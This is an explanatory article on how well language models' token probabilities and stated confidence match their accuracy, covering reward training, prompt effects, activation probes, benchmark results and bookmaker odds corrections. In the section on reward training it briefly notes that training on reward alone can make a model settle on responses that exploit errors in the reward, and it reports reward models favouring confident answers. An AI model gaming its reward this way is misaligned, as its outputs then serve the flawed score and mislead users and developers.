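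A model's token probability for an answer matches the probability that the answer is correct when the text that follows a question is its correct answer, as in a reliable quiz book. Questions about the future are further from this ideal, because the model's training text doesn't record the outcome. The model's probabilities can still reflect how similar events turned out and what people predicted, but calibration on quiz questions doesn't guarantee calibration on forecasts.

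### One answer in several wordings

Even when the text is reliable, the probability of an answer's exact wording can be far below the total probability of all wordings with the same meaning. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) give the example of a model that is asked for the capital of France and could answer "Paris", "It's Paris" or a full sentence. The table uses invented probabilities, counts each word as one token and ignores the token that ends an answer.

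| Answer | Token probabilities | Product | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 0.50 | 50% | 50% |
| It's Paris | 0.28 × 0.90 | 25% | 50% |
| The capital is Paris | 0.20 × 0.90 × 0.90 × 0.93 | 15% | 62% |

The three wordings together have a probability of about 90%, but the most likely one has only 50%. Taking the geometric mean of the token probabilities doesn't solve this. The highest mean is only 62%, and it belongs to the least likely wording, because most of that sentence is easy to predict once it has begun. Getting 90% requires adding the probabilities of all three wordings.

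In *Surface Form Competition* (2021), Holtzman, West and colleagues named the problem that words such as "computer" and "PC" compete for the same limited probability. A model that ranks multiple-choice options by probability can therefore choose the wrong one. *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) illustrates this with the options "whirlpool bath" and "puddle". Other names for a whirlpool bath may take so much of its probability that "puddle" ranks higher.

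The same paper gives a test of whether the competition could matter. If the top two options have probabilities of 60% and 30%, only 10% is left for all other text. Even if the second option received all of that 10%, it would still rank second. If the top two have 30% and 20%, the remaining 50% could easily reverse their order.

Holtzman and colleagues propose dividing each option's probability after the question by its probability in the same kind of task with the question left out. Suppose "puddle" has a probability of 3% with the question and 1% without it, while "whirlpool bath" has 2% and 0.1%. The question makes "puddle" three times as likely and "whirlpool bath" twenty times as likely, so the method ranks "whirlpool bath" first. This can improve the ranking, but the ratios of 3 and 20 are not probabilities that an option is correct.

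### Why predicting text can produce calibration

Developers train base models to minimize the log score of their next-token predictions. Since this is a proper scoring rule, miscalibration makes the score worse. Suppose that whenever a model assigns its top answer a probability of 70%, summed over all wordings, that answer is right only 60% of the time. If we treat all other answers as one alternative, the model's average log score in these cases is 0.696. Lowering the 70% to 60% each time would reduce the score to 0.673.

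Multiplying the probability of every wording of a model's favorite answer by 0.64, then rescaling all the probabilities to sum to one, lowers the model's confidence in that answer from 70% to 60%. The size of such an adjustment may depend on the model's confidence but on nothing else about the question. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model's confidence in its favorite answers is perfectly calibrated exactly when no adjustment of this kind would improve its log score.

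This proves that an ideally trained model would be calibrated, but real training doesn't find every possible improvement. The researchers assume that it finds the ones the model can easily learn. They base this assumption, and their view of which improvements are easy, on proofs of weaker results.

An adjustment should be easy if the model can predict, from the question alone, how often it would give each answer over many attempts. It doesn't need to predict which answer is correct. A model writes one token at a time, so to make "Paris" less likely, it has to adjust the first token rather than only the later ones. That requires an estimate of how often an answer that starts with "It's" will end in "Paris". Such an estimate is plausible for the capital of France, but much less so for a long calculation, where the result depends on steps the model has not yet written.

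### Calibration by meaning

Nakkiran and colleagues tested the theory with semantic confidence, the share of a model's sampled answers that have the most common meaning. They drew 50 answers to each question at the model's unaltered probabilities and grouped them by meaning. If 35 of the 50 answers mean Paris, the confidence is 70%. To check calibration, they compared this confidence with how often the most common answer was right.

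The models came from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families, among others, and had from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The researchers used four sets of open-ended questions: grade-school mathematics, harder mathematics, trivia, and factual questions chosen to be difficult for OpenAI's older models. They asked the models to answer with a word or short phrase, a full sentence or, in mathematics only, reasoning followed by an answer. Each prompt included five worked examples in that style. This gave over 650 combinations of model, question set and style.

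Nearly all base models were well calibrated when they answered without reasoning. Whether they answered in a phrase or a sentence made little difference, as the theory predicts, because the meaning stays the same. Model size didn't affect calibration either. Models with under a billion parameters were often wrong, but their confidence was correspondingly low. Earlier studies had found that larger base models were better calibrated on multiple-choice questions, so the absence of a size effect may be specific to semantic confidence.

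Post-trained models, which are further trained on instructions and rewards, were often miscalibrated and usually overconfident. To find out which part of this training was responsible, the researchers compared three versions of a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters. The base version and a version trained to imitate example responses were better calibrated than a third version also trained on preferences between responses. Unlike preference training, imitation training uses the same log score as the original training. The comparison supports the theory well, but covers only one model family and one kind of preference training.

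Reasoning before answering also broke calibration in mathematics, even in base models, which became underconfident. Suppose 40% of a model's attempts at a problem reach the right answer, and the other 60% make a variety of mistakes. The most common answer is then right, but the semantic confidence is only 40%. A recalibration slope above 1 would push that 40% further down, so the correction needs a positive intercept. Post-trained models that reasoned were underconfident on the grade-school problems and overconfident on the harder ones.

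The researchers also tested their explanation. They trained small add-ons to five base models from the Qwen family to predict, from the question alone, the distribution of the model's answers to grade-school problems. Where the add-on predicted badly, the model also tended to be badly calibrated. Most of these cases involved reasoning. This test is better evidence for the mechanism than the failure of reasoning models alone, because it measures the condition the theory depends on.

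Semantic confidence also has weaknesses. It requires generating many answers instead of one, and even with 50 samples, the estimate of a true share of 70% has a standard error of about 6 percentage points. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) adds that grouping answers by meaning can introduce errors, and that longer responses may need a separate assessment of each factual claim.

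For yes-or-no forecasts, testing only the model's top answers can also miss a bias toward yes or no. Suppose a model always gives its top answer a probability of 70%. Half the time that answer is yes, and it is right in 60% of those cases. The other half it is no, and it is right in 80%. The model passes because its top answers are right 70% of the time overall. But it gives yes too high a probability in both cases, since events it gives 70% happen 60% of the time and events it gives 30% happen 20% of the time. Correcting these forecasts on the log-odds scale requires an intercept of about −0.5.

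### How reward training changes the probabilities

After the base model has learned to predict text, developers usually train it to produce responses that earn a high reward. The reward may come from a second model that predicts which responses people prefer, or from a program that checks whether an answer is correct. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that training on reward alone can make a model settle on a few responses that exploit errors in the reward. Developers therefore often subtract from the reward a penalty for moving away from the starting model, which we can assume for simplicity is the base model.

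Consider a question with two possible answers, A and B. Let p be the base model's probability of A, x its probability after training, and r_A and r_B the rewards. Training then tries to maximize the average reward minus the penalty:

x × r_A + (1−x) × r_B − β × [x log(x/p) + (1−x) log((1−x)/(1−p))]

Here β is the weight of the penalty and has nothing to do with the interest factor β in the discussion of locked-up capital. The expression in square brackets is zero when x equals p and grows as they move apart. At the maximum, a small change in x gains as much reward as it costs in penalty. Setting the derivative to zero gives:

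log odds of x = log odds of p + (r_A − r_B)/β

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) derives the general version for any number of responses. This version multiplies each base probability by exp(reward/β) and rescales the results to sum to one. The formula for risk-neutral probabilities has the same form, with the value of a dollar in place of exp(reward/β).

Suppose the base model gives A 70% and B 30%, A's reward is 1 higher than B's, and β is 0.5. The odds of A rise from 2.33 to 2.33 × e², or 17.2, and its probability becomes 94.5%, although nobody has learned anything new about the answer. The table shows the result for other values of β.

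| β | Odds of A multiplied by | Probability of A after training |
|---|---|---|
| No reward training | 1 | 70% |
| 2 | 1.65 | 79.4% |
| 1 | 2.72 | 86.4% |
| 0.5 | 7.39 | 94.5% |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | 99.998% |

As β approaches zero, the model gives only the answer with the highest reward. If B earned the higher reward instead, a β of 0.5 would lower the probability of A from 70% to 24%, and B would replace A as the most likely answer.

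The kind of distortion depends on the reward. If people preferred optimistic answers and the reward for "yes" were always 1 higher than for "no", every forecast would shift upward by the same amount in log odds. With a β of 0.5, correcting this would require an intercept of −2 and a slope of 1.

A reward for being right causes a different problem, because it favors giving the likelier answer more often than that answer is correct. Suppose a model gets a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and "yes" is right for 70% of questions of a certain kind that the model can't tell apart. A model that says "yes" 70% of the time and "no" 30% of the time is right in 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3, or 58%, of cases. It would be right in 70% of cases if it always said "yes".

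With a β of 0.5, the formula raises 60% to 69%, 70% to 84% and 90% to 98%. These increases nearly double the log odds, so undoing them requires a slope of between 0.5 and 0.6. The model's accuracy improves, but its token probabilities become worse estimates of the chance that an answer is correct. That is reasonable for a developer who wants correct answers, but it will mislead a reader who takes 84% to be that chance.

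*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets the formula as a Bayesian update in which the base model is the prior, the reward is the evidence, and the trained model gives the updated probabilities. The mathematics is sound, but the evidence is about whether a response is good by the reward's standard. The update would give the probability of a future event only if the reward measured how strongly new information supports each outcome, which user approval and points for correct answers don't do.

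Actual training only approximates the formula, and the reward varies between responses, so a commercial model is unlikely to show a single shift of log 7.39. Experiments do show a change in the predicted direction. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) followed open models through successive stages of training and found that first-token probabilities became more concentrated at every stage, including imitation. Because a more accurate model should also be more confident, greater concentration is a fault only when confidence rises faster than accuracy. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reviews evidence that reward models often give higher scores to confident responses whether or not they are correct, which would have this effect.

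### The text before the answer

A token probability also depends on the preceding text, which can change it far more than reward training does in the example above. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, measured this effect using four sets of questions and five open post-trained models with about 7 to 9 billion parameters each. They first asked each model for its best guess and the probability that it was correct. They then kept the guess and its grade (right or wrong) fixed and calculated the guess's probability after different introductory texts. They used the geometric mean of the token probabilities as the score, so the length of the answer had little effect.

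In one condition, the guess followed only the question and the word "Answer", and in another it followed the full instructions that had originally produced it. The table shows averages over the 20 combinations of model and question set, with AUROC as the measure of ranking.

| Text before the answer | Mean token score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | .149 | .568 |
| Original instructions | .732 | .757 |

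Accuracy was the same in both rows because the answers were the same. When the models were given only the question, their scores were lower than the share of correct answers in 18 of the 20 combinations. With the original instructions, the scores were higher than that share in all 20. The models would therefore appear underconfident in most combinations under the first method, but overconfident in all of them under the second.

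The rise in AUROC is the more serious problem. Recalibration could undo a rise in token scores that left the answers in the same order, but here the order changed, and the new order separated right from wrong answers much better. The models' stated probabilities for the same guesses had an AUROC of .702, so the choice of text determined whether token scores looked better or worse than stated probabilities.

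Kim and Kang added the parts of the instructions one at a time to see which mattered. Most of the improvement came from telling the model to give only its best guess and to keep it short. With the word "Answer" still in front of the guess, this instruction raised the mean score from .185 to .562 and the AUROC from .549 to .722. Asking for a probability as well barely changed the ranking.

Competition between wordings is a likely explanation. After a bare question, a post-trained model may be about to write a full sentence, so a one-word answer is improbable even when the model almost always gives that answer in some form. The score then partly measures how well the wording fits the prompt. An instruction to be brief removes much of this effect. When the researchers gave the models lettered options and asked for a letter, which leaves little choice of wording, the difference between contexts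 was small for four of the five models. The comparison isn't exact, because the simpler text in that test already told the models to give only a letter.

The original instructions aren't a neutral standard either. The models generated their guesses by taking the likeliest token at each step after those instructions, so the guesses score high there partly because of how they were selected. The researchers also collected guesses that the same models made under a simpler instruction. When scored after the original instructions, these averaged .187 lower than the original guesses, but the two sets scored almost the same after the bare question.

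Four larger models, with up to 72 billion parameters, showed shifts at least as large as those of the smaller ones. Base models showed smaller shifts, with no consistent improvement in ranking, but many of their responses were unusable because they weren't in the requested format. The experiment covers short factual answers, and forecasts could behave differently. Still, Kim and Kang found that a correction fitted with one introductory text didn't work with another, so anyone who corrects token probabilities using past results should keep that text fixed.

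### Models that still show token probabilities

Anyone who runs an open model can read its token probabilities. With a commercial model, the company decides whether to give them to developers, usually as logarithms called logprobs. OpenAI has largely stopped providing them for its most capable models. The September entry for GPT-6 Astra in OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) lists logprobs as unsupported. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, developers may request logprobs from the GPT-6 family only if they turn off the model's reasoning. They can't turn it off in GPT-6.1 Sol, but they can in GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, so these three should still be able to return logprobs.

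A model may return only some of its token probabilities. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, users reported that several models from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4 returned the probability of the chosen token, but only when reasoning was off. They also reported that some of these models gave an error when asked for the probabilities of two or more candidate tokens. This limits their use for forecasting, because a reader who sees 45% for "Yes" needs to know whether "No" has 50% or 5%.

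Google added logprobs to Gemini on its cloud platform in July 2025 (Dong, 2025, *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*). A developer later asked on Google's forum why newer models lacked them (*Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*), and a reply confirmed that the Gemini 3 models no longer return logprobs and that this was intentional. The developer reported that the feature still worked on the older Gemini 2.5 Flash.

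For a model that reasons before answering, the missing token probabilities would be less useful than they appear. Suppose a model writes 100 chains of reasoning about a forecast, and 70 conclude that the event will happen while 30 conclude that it won't. The answer token mostly repeats the chain's conclusion, so "Yes" might have a probability of 99% after each of the 70 chains and 1% after each of the others. A user who sees one response would read 99% or 1%, while the average over all the chains is about 70%. Users can estimate that average without logprobs by asking the same question many times and counting the answers, but they still need to check the resulting share against outcomes.

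## What a model's stated confidence measures

Anyone can ask a model how sure it is, even if the company that provides it withholds its token probabilities. The model's answer, called its verbalized confidence, usually carries some information about whether the model is right, though often less than its internal computations do. The stated confidence may be too high on one task and too low on another, and the size of the error also varies.

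### How the number arises

A model that writes "Canberra, 90% sure" produces the "90" the same way it produces "Canberra", by picking a likely next token. If it assigns probabilities of 40% to "90", 30% to "95", 20% to "80" and 10% to "60", its stated confidence will vary from one attempt to the next. Nothing in the process checks these figures against how often the model has been right. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) argues that a model learns from text how people talk about certainty, which need not match how often those people are right.

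Models also produce round numbers, as people do. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models, five of which their makers market as reasoning models. On questions about life expectancy, 61% of the reasoning models' stated confidences were multiples of 5%, compared with 91% for the other models. For the three models whose token probabilities the researchers could read, fewer than 1% of those probabilities were multiples of 5%.

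A model's stated confidence can also come from the prompt. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) asked models four-option questions and told them that 25 means a random guess. Some questions were meant to be unknowable, such as the color of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. The better models tended to state 25% on these, even though they answered far more than a quarter of them correctly. They may have used 25% to mean "I don't know".

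Training on human preferences raises a model's stated confidence. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) asked models for their confidence on a scale from 0 to 10, before and after such training. The answers were spread over much of the scale before the training and were mostly near the top afterwards.

One likely cause is that this training penalizes doubt. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) examined a reward model, which predicts the responses people will prefer. Plain statements scored 4.03 on average, statements with added certainty 0.82, and statements with added doubt −1.86. Human raters similarly disliked doubt but did not prefer added certainty. These scores are for phrases such as "I think" rather than percentages, so they explain the rise in stated percentages only if models treat the two alike.

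### Comparisons with token probability

In 2022, Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans trained GPT-3 to state its confidence on arithmetic questions with reasonable calibration. In 2023, Katherine Tian and colleagues found that several commercial models trained on human preferences stated confidences that were better calibrated than their token probabilities. Results were mixed for Llama 2, an open model. In 2024, however, Miao Xiong and colleagues reported that stated confidence was usually too high, although less so in more capable models, and that agreement among several sampled answers was a better guide.

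Later comparisons don't support a general preference for stated confidence. Kim and Kang used Tian's prompt on five open models and found an average ECE of .433 for stated confidence. Token probability averaged about .31, whether the models were given a bare question or the original instructions. Michael and colleagues found the two measures about equally well calibrated for GPT-4o and two Llama models, but those models reasoned before answering, which makes token probability a poor measure.

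The gap in calibration between stated confidence and token probability can also depend on the language of the question. In *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence*, Grimbly (2026) gave seven open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters the same multiple-choice questions in English and in 16 African languages. In English, stated confidence and token probability had about the same expected calibration error (ECE). In the African languages, the ECE was .561 for stated confidence and .429 for token probability. The two measures came from separate prompts, which sometimes led to different answers, but the gap remained when the answers agreed.

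The models got about half as many questions right in the African languages as in English, but their stated confidence didn't fall nearly enough to match. Logistic recalibration, fitted separately for each model and language, lowered the ECE of stated confidence to .04. The AUROC stayed near .54, so the recalibrated confidence was still almost useless for deciding which answers to trust.

### When every answer gets a high number

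Stated confidence can be even less informative in small models. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Cacioli (2026) asked Gemma 3 4B, a Google model with about 4 billion parameters, 1,000 trivia questions. The model stated near-maximum confidence 97.7% of the time and was right 57.2% of the time, with an AUROC of .554. A correction could lower its near-maximum ratings to about 57%, but they would remain nearly as uninformative as the flat forecaster's 70%. Cacioli also reports from an earlier study that instruction-tuned models with 3 to 9 billion parameters generally state near-maximum confidence on more than 90% of questions.

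Kim and Kang tested whether stated confidence depends on the answer at all. They inserted an answer and let the model write only the probability. On average, the model gave correct answers a probability just .056 higher than it gave plausible wrong answers to the same question, taken from other models. In 46% of pairs the two answers got the same probability, and in 22% the wrong answer got the higher one. If ties count as half, the correct answer got the higher probability about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

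The numbers did depend somewhat on the answer. When the researchers inserted the correct answer to a different question, the average fell to .183. The models could therefore detect an answer that didn't fit the question, but they couldn't reliably detect a false answer that did. When a model had got a question wrong, it assigned about the same confidence to its own answer as to the correct one.

Stated confidence depended more on an answer's wording than on whether it was correct. For trivia questions with several accepted answers, replacing one accepted answer with the dataset's standard form raised stated confidence by .114, about twice the difference between correct answers and plausible wrong ones. The standard form is usually the one the model would have written. Someone who uses a model to check answers from elsewhere may therefore be partly measuring how familiar the wording is to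 the model.

### Accuracy signals inside the model

Despite these failures, studies of open models suggest that a model often has information about whether it is right, but that its stated confidence reflects this information poorly.

As a model processes text, each layer computes a long list of numbers called activations. Researchers can look for a weighted sum of these numbers that predicts some property of the answer. The weights define a direction in the space of activations, and the activations' position along that direction is a signal of the property.

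Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, looked for two such directions in 7- and 8-billion-parameter models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. For the first, they asked each question 50 times, without mentioning confidence, and recorded the share of right answers. In the base version of Qwen2.5 7B, one weighted sum of the activations correlated at .80 with that share. For the second, they asked only how confident the model was that it could answer, and found a direction that predicted the stated number.

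The directions for the accuracy signal and the stated confidence had a cosine similarity below .04 in every layer, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. This is some evidence that the model stores the two largely separately, but it is limited because two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are also nearly at right angles, and the signals themselves could still be correlated. When Miao and Ungar instead compared average activations for high and low confidence with those for high and low accuracy, the similarity reached +.26. It fell as low as −.63 when the model solved the problem and rated its confidence in the same response.

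Miao and Ungar also changed the activations directly, a technique called steering. Adding a multiple of the confidence direction to Llama 3.1 8B's activations on mathematics problems raised its average stated confidence from 45% to 86%, and subtracting the same amount lowered it to 18%. This shows that the direction has a causal effect on stated confidence. They then used the accuracy signal to decide how far to steer each answer, which improved calibration by a factor of four to seven.

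Cacioli's results for Gemma are similar. On the trivia questions, stated confidence had an AUROC of .554, while a signal from the last layer scored .805 and even the spread of the probabilities for the first token scored .701.

Reading the accuracy signal can do more than refitting an intercept and slope, because it adds information and can change how answers rank by confidence. It requires a set of questions with known answers and access to the model's activations, which users of commercial models don't have. The experiments don't show whether the gap between the accuracy signal and stated confidence is as wide in much larger models.

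### Calibration of frontier models in 2026

The best recent models do much better than these small ones. ffrench-Constant and colleagues tested 15 models on 200 private questions about spatial reasoning, precise mathematics, the wording of well-known books, and unknowable facts. The table compares some of the results with those of a person who had internet access and one minute per question.

| Model or person | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score |
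|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | .069 | .103 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | .086 | .103 |
| Human tester | 70.5% | .053 | .105 |
| GPT-5, standard effort | 76.6% | .067 | .117 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.0% | .096 | .145 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | .198 | .213 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | .344 | .367 |

Guessing at random and always stating 25% would give a Brier score of .1875, and five of the 15 models did worse. Claude Opus 4.6 used the whole range of numbers and was, on average, slightly underconfident in all four categories. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small model of the same generation as the Gemini leader, almost always stated either about 25% or more than 80%. Knowing a model's maker or release date is therefore not enough to choose a correction.

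A newer model was overconfident in a different setting. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), an audit of question answering by AI agents, found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol stated a confidence of 90% or more for almost all its answers. Its confidence in those answers averaged about 98%, but about 82% of them were right. Anthropic's Fable 5 stated a wider range of confidence levels. It was close to calibrated in the easier of two conditions and mildly overconfident when the evidence was buried.

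The largest gap appeared in research mathematics. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra for 100 unsolved conjectures from geometric analysis, each with a stated probability of at least 50% that the model could settle it. They excluded conjectures that turned out to be unclear or already solved, which left 87. The model's average stated probability was 61.7%, and it settled nine of the 87, or 10.3%.

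The model's confidence ratings still ranked the problems usefully, with an AUROC of .714. It settled four of the 17 conjectures it had rated at 75% or more, and five of the other 70. A mathematician deciding how to use computing time could reasonably start with the highest-rated conjectures, without treating any of the ratings as a probability.

Pulling these numbers toward 50% would hardly help, because even the ratings already near 50% were far too high. The model settled only two of the 42 conjectures it had rated between 50% and 59%. Correcting those ratings requires lowering the intercept by about 3 in log odds. That amount probably wouldn't be right for conjectures a mathematician picked, because the model chose its own problems by their stated probability, and choosing the highest of many uncertain estimates tends to select those that are too high.

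### Easy questions and hard ones

Much of this variation fits what psychologists call the hard–easy effect, in which people are overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. Michael and colleagues found the same effect in language models. The 11 models they tested averaged 88% confidence and 79% accuracy across all tests, but most were underconfident on easy science and reading questions and overconfident on hard logic puzzles.

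To vary difficulty without changing the topic, the researchers asked models to guess the age at which a person would die, given the person's sex and an age the person had already reached. The models also stated the probability that the guess would be within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. The researchers then calculated the true probabilities from US life tables.

| Margin allowed | Average stated confidence | True probability |
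|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 34.2% | 9.6% |
| 20 years | 80.5% | 92.0% |

Confidence rose with the margin, but not by enough. The reasoning models did much better. Averaged over all margins, their stated confidence was 53.5% and their true probability of success was 54.2%, compared with 66.5% and 52.8% for the other models. This need not conflict with Miao and Ungar's finding that solving a problem and rating it together makes confidence worse, because they studied much smaller models that developers hadn't trained to reason at length.

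### Facts and forecasts

Language models are usually overconfident on factual questions, but some researchers report that they are underconfident when forecasting future events. Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) write in *AIA Forecaster* that models hedge, giving perhaps 60% to an event with a true chance of 85%, and that moving their system's forecasts further from 50% improved them. If this is right, the same model can need a slope below 1 for its factual answers and above 1 for its forecasts.

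The table shows the effect of applying one correction to both factual answers and forecasts. Factual answers given with 95% confidence are assumed to be right 80% of the time, which implies a slope of 0.47 if the intercept is zero. Forecasts are assumed to need a slope of 1.5.

| | Stated | True frequency | After the factual correction | After the forecast correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual answer | 95% | 80% | 80% | 99% |
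| Forecast | 80% | 89% | 66% | 89% |

In each case, the wrong correction gives a worse number than no correction at all.

The evidence that models hedge on forecasts is mixed, however. Nel (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, gave five models 300 questions from Kalshi that settled after the models' training data ended. The best calibrated model, Claude Opus 4.5, made forecasts that were too extreme. Of the events it gave about a 95% chance, 70% happened, and of those it gave about a 5% chance, 19% happened. Correcting these forecasts requires a slope of about 0.4 in log-odds. The two groups together contain only 56 forecasts.

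Nel reports a far larger ECE of .395 for GPT-5.2, but that figure is probably misleading. The prompt asked for the probability of "yes", but the model gave only one figure below 50%. It must often have answered "no", because only 40% of the questions resolved to yes and it was right on 65%. It therefore seems to have stated its confidence in whichever answer it chose. If so, it averaged 80% confidence and 65% accuracy, so it was still clearly overconfident.

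*Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) also found every model overconfident on yes-or-no forecasts and date predictions. GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, strongly favored "no", while GPT-5.4 favored "yes", so recalibrating them would require intercepts of opposite sign, whatever their slopes.

Sports forecasts show less overconfidence. In *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (2026), the outcomes that each of the four agents favored happened more often than the agent had predicted. But favorites also won more often than the bookmaker's odds implied in that tournament, so even a well-calibrated forecaster might have looked too cautious. *LLM-SoccerArena* (2026) found no consistent bias in soccer forecasts averaged over seven models. Averaging can hide overconfidence, because forecasts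 of 95% from one model and 55% from another average to 75%.

### Why the same model can seem too bold and too cautious

Part of the disagreement may come from how researchers group forecasts. Suppose half of all events have a 90% chance and the other half a 10% chance. A model identifies the right group 80% of the time and states 90% or 10% accordingly. For events with a true chance of 90%, its average forecast is 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 10%, or 74%, which looks like hedging. But by the same arithmetic, only 74% of the events to which it gives 90% happen, which is overconfidence.

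Both descriptions are accurate, but only the second helps a reader who knows the stated number and wants the true frequency. The right correction for this model shrinks its forecasts, with a slope of about 0.48. Someone who saw only that the model gave likely events an average of 74% might stretch the forecasts instead and make them worse. Examples of cautious forecasts for near-certain events are therefore weak evidence for stretching. Alur and colleagues report that stretching improved their forecasts' score, which is much better evidence, although their system combines several forecasts and the combining could cause some of the caution.

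The same kind of noise could produce part of the hard–easy effect, as Michael and colleagues note for people. The choice of questions therefore also affects the sign of the error. A model has more chances to be too cautious on a test full of near-certain events, and more chances to be too sure on one made up of close contests.

There may also be a real difference between how models express confidence about facts and about forecasts. People usually state facts plainly and add cautions when they write about the future, and models trained on such text could do the same. Alur and colleagues found that models gave a 95% forecast for an outcome that was certain and defended it by saying that something unexpected might happen. They suspect the cause is training on human preferences, which other researchers blame for overconfidence about facts. This training could cause both if raters like assurance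 about facts and caution about the future, but that is a guess.

The two numbers also have different scales. Confidence in an answer runs from the chance of guessing right, 25% with four options, up to 100%. A forecast of "yes" can fall anywhere from 0% to 100%, and 50% favors neither outcome. Anyone fitting a correction should therefore treat the two kinds of question separately and check that the model is reporting the probability the prompt asked for.

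### Confidence and willingness to answer

A model can also express doubt by declining to answer. That decision depends on the scoring as well as on the chance of being right. Suppose a right answer earns one point and declining earns zero. If a wrong answer also earns zero, guessing is worthwhile even with a 5% chance of being right. If a wrong answer loses one point, answering is worthwhile only when that chance is above 50%. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, which encourages models to guess.

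Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, measures this behavior with 6,000 questions described in *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025). Its "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers a model gives divided by the number of questions it fails to answer correctly, including those it declines to answer.

These rates don't measure how much a model knows, because a model can reach a rate near zero by declining to answer almost every question. In one of Artificial Analysis's 2026 rankings, MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, had the lowest rate, at 1%, and the next lowest were 12% and 13%. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 67%, but its rate was not among the three lowest. Comparisons over time also need care, because in October 2026 the firm removed questions that had become too easy.

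The rates also don't measure calibration. A model that guesses every time but states 10% confidence in its wild guesses could be perfectly calibrated, while one that declines half the questions could still be overconfident on the rest.

A model's willingness to answer affects how its stated confidence should be read. Suppose two models each know the answers to 60 out of 100 questions, and both state 90% whenever they answer. The first guesses wrongly on 24 of the other 40 and declines the rest, so 71% of its answers are right. The second guesses wrongly on only two and declines the rest, so 97% of its answers are right. The stated 90% is much too high for the first model and too low for the second, although both know the same facts. A correction fitted to a model's past answers can therefore stop working if the developer makes the model more or less willing to guess.

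## Normalizing odds and temperature scaling

The simplest corrections use only the quoted numbers. A bookmaker's odds on a football match correspond to prices that add up to more than one, and several formulas remove the excess. One of these formulas is the same calculation as temperature scaling, a common correction for language models. With a bookmaker's odds, the size of the excess determines how strong the correction is. A model's probabilities already add up to one, so the strength has to be set another way, usually by using questions with known answers.

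### Removing a bookmaker's margin

Decimal odds give the total payout on a $1 bet. If the odds on a home win are 1.67, a payout of $1 costs 1/1.67, or 60 cents. Suppose the inverse odds are .60 for a home win, .30 for a draw and .15 for an away win. Buying a $1 payout on all three costs $1.05 and returns $1 whatever the result, and the excess of .05 is called the overround.

The multiplicative method divides each number by the sum, which gives .571, .286 and .143. Whelan points out in *Calculating the Bookmaker's Profit Margin* that this recovers the probabilities the bookmaker used if the margin is the same on every outcome. Bettors would then lose 4.8% on average whichever outcome they chose. If longshots carry a larger margin than favorites, dividing by the sum leaves the longshots' probabilities too high.

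The power method instead raises each number to a common exponent k, chosen so that the results add up to one:

.60^k + .30^k + .15^k = 1

All three numbers are below one, so a larger exponent makes each of them smaller, and only one exponent makes them sum to one. An exponent of 1 gives a sum of 1.05, and an exponent of 1.1 gives .96. The solution is about 1.054, which gives probabilities of .584, .281 and .135.

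A third method comes from the economist Hyun Song Shin, who blamed the favorite–longshot bias on insiders. Whelan (2024), in *On Estimates of Insider Trading in Sports Betting*, sets out the model. A share z of the money comes from people who know the result in advance. All other bettors are certain of some outcome, and the share of them who back each outcome equals its true probability. Insiders who back a winning longshot cost the bookmaker a large payout, so the bookmaker protects itself by offering especially poor odds on longshots. If the bookmaker makes no profit on average, the probabilities follow from the inverse odds r_i and their sum s:

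p_i = (√(z² + 4(1−z) × r_i²/s) − z) / (2(1−z))

Nobody observes z, but only one value makes the probabilities add up to one. In the example, z is about .025, so insiders place 2.5% of all the money, and the probabilities are .580, .284 and .136. But insiders place about 16% of the money on the away team when it is going to win, compared with 4% of the money on the home team when it is going to win.

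| Method | Home win | Draw | Away win | Average loss on a home-win bet | Average loss on an away-win bet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplicative | .571 | .286 | .143 | 4.8% | 4.8% |
| Shin | .580 | .284 | .136 | 3.3% | 9.4% |
| Power | .584 | .281 | .135 | 2.7% | 9.8% |

An even simpler approach, the additive method, subtracts an equal part of the excess from every outcome. According to documentation on the R Project's site for the statistical language R, this can produce negative probabilities for longshots, and it gives the same answer as Shin's method when there are only two outcomes. The Kalshi order book described earlier has two outcomes, with Yes at 74 cents and No at 29. Subtracting half of the 3-cent excess from each gives 72.5% for Yes, which is also the midpoint of the bid and the ask. An exchange that displays midpoints is therefore showing the same number Shin's method would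 give, whether or not any insiders are trading.

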